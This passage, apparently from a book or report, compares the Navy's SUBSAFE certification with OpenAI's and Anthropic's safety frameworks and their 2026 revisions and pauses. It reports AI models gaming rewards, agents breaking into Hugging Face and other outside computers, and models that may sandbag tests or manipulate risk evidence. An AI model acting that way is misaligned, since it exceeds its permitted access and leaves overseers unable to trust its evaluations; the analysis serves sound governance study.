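The checklist is also much less demanding than the reviews in the earlier cases. It takes a few minutes, and most problems it reveals are easy to correct, such as a missing dose of antibiotics. A surgeon with a full list of operations may resent the delay but rarely has to cancel anything. Even a clear success in the operating theatre would therefore be weak evidence that the same kind of procedure could stop a launch or delay an airliner.

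## The US Navy's submarine safety programme and high-reliability organisations

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme has a written procedure that keeps a finished submarine in port until three separate offices agree that the evidence of its safety is complete. By October 2003, forty years after the programme began, the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under it.

### The loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the American coast, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation, though nobody knows the exact cause.

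Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, but only where this would not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to rise, probably because ice had blocked the air pipes.

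The ultrasound test had worked, and the roughly 20 bad joints it found were a strong reason to check the others. Even if only 8 per cent of Thresher's joints were bad, that meant 240 bad joints. The schedule had already limited how many joints the yard would examine, so nobody needed to falsify or overrule a result.

The Navy immediately restricted how deep its submarines could dive, and created SUBSAFE less than two months later. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, each submarine remained under depth and manoeuvring limits until independent reviewers recertified it. The Navy therefore limited what its fleet could do in the middle of the Cold War, although it did so after a very public failure, as the FAA did after the door-plug accident.

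### Narrow rules and complete records

SUBSAFE aims to keep the sea out and to make sure a flooded submarine can recover. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers use "boundary books" to record which structures and components matter for these aims, and they apply the SUBSAFE rules to everything inside the boundary.

NASA (2002), which sent a team to study the programme, found that the Navy made little use of calculated probabilities. A weld, for example, either meets the standard or fails it. This removes one way to bias the assessment, because nobody can keep a project on schedule by changing a risk estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Deciding whether to grant a waiver still requires judgement.

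Certification depends on "objective quality evidence", meaning records of observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Examples are a weld form, a pressure-test result and the signature of the worker who did the job. Sullivan told Congress that even excellent work by skilled people does not count towards certification without such evidence. The people who want to sail must therefore prove that the submarine meets the requirements. If a valve's test record is missing, the submarine fails certification even if every engineer in the yard trusts the valve. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, missing data about cold O-rings weakened the case for delay.

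The Navy divides authority among three offices. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. A technical authority is responsible for the requirements, and its specialists hold formal warrants to make decisions in their own fields, including whether to grant waivers. A safety office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does the work, including Navy headquarters. Some audits examine the records and equipment of one submarine, and others examine whether a shipyard or contractor has sound working practices.

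### One faulty valve

Suppose a shipyard is overhauling a submarine and receives a new valve for a seawater pipe. Inspectors check its markings and analyse the metal, then find that the valve's wall is slightly thinner than the drawing requires.

The yard can order another valve, which might take three weeks, or ask for a waiver. Its engineers may approve small departures within the technical authority's written limits. Anything larger goes to the authority, where the specialist responsible has to identify the risk, discuss it with the programme manager and the safety office, and decide. The programme manager can explain the consequences of a three-week delay, but cannot approve the valve.

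If the specialist refuses, the yard has to fit the replacement. This means opening a system the Navy has already certified, so the yard must follow a procedure called re-entry control. Someone authorises the job, workers follow written instructions and sign for what they did, and an independent reviewer checks the records before closing the file. Auditors later sample work from across the submarine and trace at least three critical components in detail. They record each fault on an "audit card", and the yard must resolve the important faults before the crew can rehearse operating the submarine at the pier.

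Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the complete file to a certifying official, with the technical authority and the safety office represented. Any of the three offices can stop the process until someone resolves its objection. Many of the submarine's designers and senior managers go on the trials, so people who approved the work share some of the danger. The Navy reviews the submarine again afterwards.

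The offices are not fully separate. The official who certifies a new submarine is also responsible for buying it. In 2002 that official, an admiral, also ran the directorate for submarines already in service, which included the safety office, so he had deadlines of his own. He still could not waive a technical requirement, because a different admiral had final authority over those requirements.

Sullivan did not tell Congress how often any of the offices had stopped a certification. That figure would be good evidence of whether the veto works in practice, and such evidence would accumulate much faster than evidence from sinkings.

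### What forty years can prove

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and had not been certified under SUBSAFE.

Chance cannot explain such a large fall, but SUBSAFE is only one of several possible causes. Design and training also changed enormously between the submarines of the 1920s and the nuclear submarines of the 1990s.

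Comparing only nuclear submarines removes some of these differences but leaves very few events. The Navy's first nuclear submarine entered service in 1954, and both losses came in the next 14 years. If a loss had been equally likely in every year up to 2003, the chance of both falling in those 14 years would be about 1 in 12. The fleet was smaller then, which makes the early losses more striking, but drawing the dividing line just after the second loss exaggerates the contrast.

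Sullivan also said that the evidence pointed to causes of Scorpion's loss that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. If he is right, the loss is neither evidence against the programme nor evidence of what happens to submarines without certification. Thresher would then be the only nuclear submarine lost in the way the rules were designed to prevent.

The Navy's inspections of its own programme in the 1980s are more informative. In 1984 it ordered a thorough evaluation of SUBSAFE, and in 1985 it set up the present safety office as an independent organisation. Auditors found faults inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and several components failed in ways that raised doubts about the quality of the work. A group of senior specialists then concluded that past success had made staff complacent and that they were starting to treat firm standards as goals.

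This was an early form of the normalization of deviance, in an organisation with strict rules and people who vividly remembered disaster. The loss of Challenger made the review more urgent, but the Navy had started it two years earlier without another submarine loss to prompt it.

### The Navy as a model for NASA

NASA started its study of the Navy in August 2002 and finished an interim report that December, six weeks before the Columbia accident. The report suggested that NASA consider copying how the Navy organised independent checks.

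The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made a stronger case for the same idea, and used the Navy's separation of powers to support its call for an independent technical authority. NASA's shuttle programme, by contrast, controlled both engineering and safety. One safety official at Johnson Space Center had duties to the centre, the programme and headquarters, and was expected to independently assess his own activities.

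The board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that checks whether the US Air Force's rockets are ready to launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches with this check and 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. It did not adjust these figures for differences between the rockets, so they are weak evidence that the checks reduce failures.

The third model was Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear power plants on the Navy's ships. By 2003 these plants had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the true rate were one accident in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of having no accidents over that period would be about 1 in 250. This is much stronger statistical evidence than the submarine losses provide, although it concerns a different programme.

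NASA (2003) found that Naval Reactors did not need a separate safety office because it had made safety part of every manager's job. Critical decisions require the agreement of all the relevant technical managers as well as the programme manager. When nobody disagrees, managers are expected to look for objections. A separate safety office is therefore not essential, but in both Navy programmes technical staff can block a manager who wants to go ahead.

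NASA at first copied the Navy's system closely. Its chief engineer gave warrants to specialists, who controlled the requirements in their fields. Within a few years the agency replaced this with its present system, in which engineering authority runs through the field centres, alongside separate authorities for safety and health. These authorities have less control over decisions than their Navy counterparts because higher managers can overrule their objections.

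### Can an organisation be that reliable?

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than expected for the work they did. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. Such organisations became known as high-reliability organisations.

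On the carriers, sailors normally followed rank and written procedure, but when flying became intense, authority passed to whoever knew most about the immediate problem. Even a junior sailor could then stop a landing. People constantly checked one another's work. The researchers concluded that good design and management could make up for a great deal of human error.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some technologies are both complex, so small faults interact in ways nobody foresaw, and "tightly coupled", so trouble spreads before anyone can understand it. He thought such systems would eventually have serious accidents however well people ran them. Thresher's last minutes fit this description. A leak disabled the electrical system and the reactor, while an unrelated fault disabled the emergency system for surfacing.

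Perrow also thought these systems made contradictory demands, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement while tight coupling requires central control. The Berkeley researchers believed they had seen carrier crews meet both demands by switching between local judgement and central control.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation and looked like a success for high-reliability theory. He found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at what he took for an intruder climbing a fence, but it was probably a bear. The alarm he raised set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots were preparing to take off in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer stopped them.

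The alarm was a safety measure, and Sagan used cases like this to argue that extra safeguards can create new dangers. Safeguards can also be less independent than they look. If two inspectors work independently and each misses one bad weld in ten, together they should miss only one in a hundred. But if the second accepts the first one's form without checking the welds, together they still miss one in ten.

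Sagan also argued that officers whose careers depended on a clean record had reasons to hide mistakes or describe them as successes, which left their superiors with less to learn from. This objection is harder for the Navy to answer than the one about complexity, because SUBSAFE depends on honest reporting.

La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed accidents could be eliminated, and that they wanted to explain why some organisations did unusually well. Their reply narrows the dispute but does not settle it. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so it could not show how many others had the same habits and still failed. Perrow's theory is also difficult to test, because an organisation with no accidents may not have operated long enough to have one. The Columbia board thought high-reliability theory described the culture NASA should have, and took Perrow's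 work as a warning that more protective layers are not always better.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, argues in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that structure, including reporting lines and pay, creates culture. If the safety engineers at a refinery report to its manager, whose bonus depends on output, they soon learn which warnings are unwelcome. If they report instead to a senior engineer at headquarters who controls their pay and promotion, they can be unpopular on site without harming their careers, and the manager learns to expect objections.

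The Columbia board also saw culture as a cause of NASA's failures, but its main remedy was a significant change in how NASA organised the shuttle programme. It thought this was more likely to control the risks than new policies and procedures, which it expected to have only a limited effect.

The Navy's experience partly supports Hopkins. Separate checks had existed since 1963 and did not prevent the complacency of the 1980s, but making the safety office independent helped to expose it. The Navy also works directly on attitudes. Every year, headquarters staff in the submarine programme must attend training based on the loss of Thresher, which includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, the head of Naval Reactors credited a culture of safety for the organisation's 55 years of success. Since the Navy has used both methods together, its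 record cannot show which matters more.

### False records

From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, the head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. According to The Day's *Metallurgist admits faking steel-test results for Navy subs*, she changed the strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches, about half of what the foundry produced for the Navy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) describes the foundry's owner, Bradken, as the Navy's leading supplier of these castings.

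The fraud began the year the Navy made its safety office independent, and it went undetected through 32 years of audits. An auditor who asked for evidence would have found a complete test record with a passing result. The shipyards' checks on delivery may not have caught it, because measuring toughness usually requires breaking a sample.

A laboratory colleague noticed altered test cards in 2017, SteelOrbis reported. Nobody has alleged that a hull failed. The Navy spent $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the parts, according to Fox News. A court sentenced Thomas to two and a half years in prison.

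Repeating a few tests would probably have exposed her much sooner. She falsified seven or eight batches a year on average. If an independent laboratory had retested one batch in 20, chosen at random, it would have had about a 98 per cent chance of selecting at least one falsified batch within ten years. The pollution trial in Gujarat used this kind of check.

Newport News Shipbuilding is one of the two American yards that build nuclear submarines. In September 2024 its president announced that some welders had knowingly broken the required procedures (Stars and Stripes, 2024). The affected ships included the submarine USS New Jersey, which the Navy had commissioned two weeks earlier. According to Janes, the company told investors that fewer than two dozen welders had failed to follow procedures consistently, and it called the affected welds a small fraction of the total. Such defects do not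 necessarily threaten the hull, and a submarine has many welds outside the SUBSAFE boundary.

In both cases, fellow workers discovered the problem. SUBSAFE makes it hard for a programme manager to overrule a finding or rewrite a requirement, but its offices can still approve skewed evidence if the person who produces it is dishonest. The Navy tries to encourage honesty by treating mistakes leniently. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine, managers do not punish honest errors, but a worker who fails to report one can face discipline.

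### A customer that can wait

The Navy may also find it easier than most organisations to refuse certification. It buys the submarines, sets the standard and pays for any delay. A late submarine means fewer patrols, but the Navy has no customers to lose to a competitor. The NASA team thought SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure because the Navy could not have a submarine without certification. Boeing, by contrast, was competing with Airbus when it promised airlines that 737 MAX pilots would need no simulator training.

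Still, NASA was under severe schedule pressure when it lost its two shuttles, even though it had no commercial rival for sending astronauts into orbit. The Navy has had financial trouble too. When the Cold War ended, American production fell from five submarines a year to one every two years, and Electric Boat, the other submarine builder, had to cut staff at every level to survive. The NASA team thought that clear, well-documented requirements had helped the company and the Navy through this period, but Sullivan warned Congress in 2003 that continued staff cuts could leave the Navy without enough people to check submarine work properly.

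The Navy's long experience with submarines may be harder to copy than its finances. Each new class builds on earlier ones, so engineers usually know what standard a pipe or weld has to meet. They had less experience to draw on when the Virginia class became the first with mainly computerised steering and diving controls. The Navy asked the aviation industry how it handled similar systems and wrote ten rules for the software. The most important was that the software must never be able to take control away from the crew.

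## How AI developers write and revise their safety frameworks

In the US Navy's submarine programme, the manager who wants a submarine to sail cannot change the standard it has to meet. AI developers mostly lack this barrier. The company that builds a model also writes the safety rules for it, tests it, decides whether it passes and can amend the rules. It publishes these rules in a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve such policies now exist, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

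### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity (such as finding flaws in software), and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Staff first need a capability threshold to compare a model with. A model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them.

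OpenAI staff then evaluate the model by running automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, since refusals would hide what it can do. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for a longer study by experts. The group also uses "holistic judgment", so the score alone does not determine whether the model has reached the threshold.

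A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this allows development to resume once the company has written down the safeguards, although a separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

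OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations, and the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. He can decide without the group. A board committee can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Amendments go through the same process, so the person who accepts a risk can also change the standard for judging it. Anthropic, another developer, separates these two powers a little more. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

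### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the protections each one required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever the company could no longer follow the safety procedures they required. The condition changed over the next two and a half years:

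| Version | When Anthropic had to hold back |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | If its safety measures could not keep up with its models |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Unless it had put adequate safeguards in place |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards and it did not |

The second version kept the promise but changed how Anthropic would test for danger. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the extra days had improved the tests and that a shorter interval led to rushed ones. The explanation is plausible, but the company was relaxing a deadline it had just missed. The same revision replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold. This put the burden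 of proof on those who wanted to proceed, but also gave them more choice of evidence.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security standard. The standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders in general. Anthropic called the change minor and, eight days later, applied the standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic should fully justify a change made so close to that first use, although a company may well discover what is practical only when it tries to meet a standard.

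The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its whole safety policy. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the overall risk depends on every developer. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. According to Firstpost's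 *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. But it has not committed to delay when a less careful competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to go ahead is greatest.

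The new version also added obligations. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and show the unredacted text to most of its staff. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. The board and the trust must approve it too if their case depends heavily on the commercially convenient argument that other companies' models would pose the danger anyway.

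The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI lab's safety promises worthless. Anthropic replies that it always intended to change the policy as it learned more. It also revised the text openly, giving its reasons and keeping old versions in a public archive, whereas NASA officials dealt with the O-ring waiver outside the usual board. But outsiders can hardly rely on a company's promise to make a sacrifice if the company may withdraw the promise once the sacrifice looks likely.

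Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others continued, had not yet arisen. In its favour, no decision to pause was known to be pending when it changed the rule. Still, the company said it expected the old rule to become a burden.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's first framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2025 version links testing to planned releases and important internal systems, and adds a checkpoint during development if forecasts suggest severe risk. OpenAI's list of twelve key changes does not include this change in when tests are required.

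OpenAI did explain other changes. It stopped tracking persuasion and moved it to other policies because it did not think the risk fitted its definition of severe harm. It also gave AI self-improvement its own category, so the revision as a whole did not simply loosen the framework.

The most disputed addition concerns competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts it plainly: if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever it did, and its own safeguards could then prevent less of the harm. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened, and it may then adjust its safeguards only if it:

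- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

These conditions are stricter than the general idea suggests. The public statement would let outsiders know that OpenAI had rewritten a rule. But OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase, and small increases add up. If ten companies each raised the risk by 5% of its original level, each could call its own share minor, but together they would have raised it by 50%. "More protective than the other developer" is also a weak requirement if that developer has almost no protection.

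Rivals can also affect the decision when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, because the group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The three conditions do not apply to this ordinary judgement.

OpenAI's models reached the Critical threshold in its safety framework before the company had finished revising the framework. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI released another model at that level in late October, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still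 gave the definition from the framework's April 2025 version.

### The case against pausing alone

The argument about careless rivals can be right even though it is convenient for the companies that make it. Suppose a careful developer is in the lead. The chance that the first very powerful model causes a catastrophe is 5 per cent if the developer does not pause, 2 per cent if it pauses to add safeguards and still finishes first, and 15 per cent if a careless rival overtakes it during the pause. With these invented figures, pausing reduces the overall risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 23 per cent. If that chance is 40 per cent, pausing raises the overall risk from 5 to about 7 per cent.

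A rule that forced the developer to stop regardless would then do harm. An agreement binding every developer would reduce the risk to 2 per cent, which is why Anthropic distinguishes between what it can promise alone and what it recommends for all developers.

The developer has to estimate how likely a rival is to overtake it and how much more careful it is than that rival. It has a commercial reason to overestimate both, and several companies could each sincerely believe that they were the careful one. Unlike the 2023 policy, Anthropic's 2026 policy makes the requirement to pause depend on these estimates, so biased estimates can now let the company avoid a pause without rewriting the policy.

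The argument also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, but companies copy one another. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it had adopted two kinds of report that paralleled Anthropic's. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If a strict policy can spread by example, a looser one probably can too. Thezvi asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

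A company also has options between continuing at full speed and stopping permanently. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, and a company is much less likely to lose its lead from a delay of a few weeks than from a delay of a year.

### Grading the frameworks

The clearest comparison of what these policies promise is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they quote the framework, explain their reasoning and suggest an improvement, so readers can check individual judgements.

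Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had on each criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score using the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
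| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The low scores partly reflect a young field, as the researchers acknowledge. Nobody yet has a proven method for measuring some of these risks. But this is the weakest explanation for the governance scores, where the gap is widest, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without new science. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

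Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company with such a policy rarely needs to rewrite it, because it already permits almost any decision. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, a practice that Stelling and colleagues warned could weaken standards across the industry.

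They found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. They point out that without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. A later third-party review also concluded that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

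The scores measure written commitments, and a company may act more or less cautiously than its policy requires. Boeing's written safety management system followed international frameworks, but its factory sent out an aircraft with four bolts missing. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, so the top score belongs to a version that no longer applies.

### Safety cases for training runs

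Some researchers want developers to make a full argument for each decision instead of relying on fixed thresholds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or release. Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments: that the model cannot cause a given harm, that safeguards would stop it, and that it is unlikely to try.

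OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". Accidents during training had made the timing of the documentation important, since a review just before release comes too late if a model has already escaped its test environment.

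IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes safety principles that OpenAI has proposed for training frontier AI. Under these principles, several senior managers, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would examine the safety case for each training run, and any one of them could veto the run. Executives in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and any incident in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert within a set time.

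This gives objectors more power than the 2025 framework, under which the chief executive can proceed without his advisory group. But most of these managers are responsible for research and have their own reasons to want the run to continue, so they are less independent than the Navy's technical authority. Linking their performance reviews to safety could help, if the company values a prevented accident as highly as a successful model.

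The guidelines also include records that nobody can secretly alter and live monitoring of what models do. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use or release of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had also introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. The advisory group "may" review these decisions, so this check appears to be optional.

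An AI safety case is as open to one-sided evidence as the Nimrod's was. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also deliberately underperform in a test, or behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. A reassuring result would then be weak evidence that the model cannot cause harm or will not try to. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and warns that reviewers would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence.

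OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A more capable model may behave in ways its predecessors never did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that developers should rethink the foundations of AI safety cases.

### Enforcement from outside

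Once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Outside experts must also review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. These experts must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism of it.

Anthropic chooses these reviewers, much as Gujarat's factories once chose their pollution auditors. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the choice and to request reviews itself. This reduces the company's control over the reviewers, but nobody assigns them at random or routinely repeats their measurements. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must justify their systems and whether those justifications are good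 enough.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including for models they use internally. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. Even the maximum fine is small for a company that spends billions on a model. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes changes easier to notice but does not prevent them.

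When regulators can enforce a company's own promises, the company also has a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published one in May for California and the EU, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers SB 53 outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Regulators may therefore be able to enforce the legal documents but not the more ambitious commitments, such as OpenAI's rule on halting development.

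The European Union relies less on companies' voluntary promises. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. These developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Act as passed in 2024 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company cannot amend the Act or the code by itself, though it still writes its own framework and supplies much of the evidence.

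In the United States, New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it cannot legally stop a company from changing its mind. That month Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Such rules would also bind rivals, which would answer the main objection to pausing alone. Large companies may also be able to afford compliance more easily than small competitors.

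At the start of December, these ideas were still proposals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just suggested legislation on the pace of AI development. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would be part of common safety standards and could change as trust in safety techniques grew. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed a limit. OpenAI thought society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. It argued that common standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind, but did not say who would enforce them.

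It suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures came from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator enforcing such a limit would still depend on the developer's measurements.

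## Training and release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to apply their safety policies to models that had already gained unauthorised access to outside computers during tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic then found that its own models had also accessed outside computers without authorisation. Both companies held back valuable work that summer, and Anthropic had already done so twice earlier in the year.

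Most public information about these decisions comes from the companies, which have an interest in appearing careful. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Decision | What prompted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training, February | Signs that a model was gaming its rewards | Training resumed from an earlier copy of the model |
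| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments, April | Faults appeared faster than staff could fix them | The freeze lasted about a month |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest run, summer | The Hugging Face incident and early test results for a model called Astra | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, summer | OpenAI's disclosure, then Anthropic's review of its own tests | Most of the work had restarted by 31 August |
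| OpenAI limits access to Astra's hacking abilities, September | Astra met the written Critical threshold | OpenAI released the model with those abilities restricted |
| OpenAI shelves a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal safety tests | OpenAI released a different GPT-6.1 model in late October |

### Why OpenAI paused training

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored restricted code execution, then decided case by case what else could resume. According to Fortune (2026), it also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the incident. OpenAI stopped the runs because of an accident, before anyone had judged a model to be at the Critical level.

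On the night of 6 August, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded under the framework that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, as it announced the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then applied its strictest security rules to all work with Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. On this occasion, OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for more caution and did not wait for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold.

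OpenAI said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no sum. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A company with a fixed number of chips for monitored work could therefore do about a sixth less of it. The loss across the whole company is smaller, because much of its computing does not need this monitoring.

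OpenAI's August and September accounts do not name the person or committee that decided to pause training. Under the framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group may have pressed him to stop, or he may have wanted to stop anyway. Only the first case would show that OpenAI's advisers can influence a costly decision when he is reluctant.

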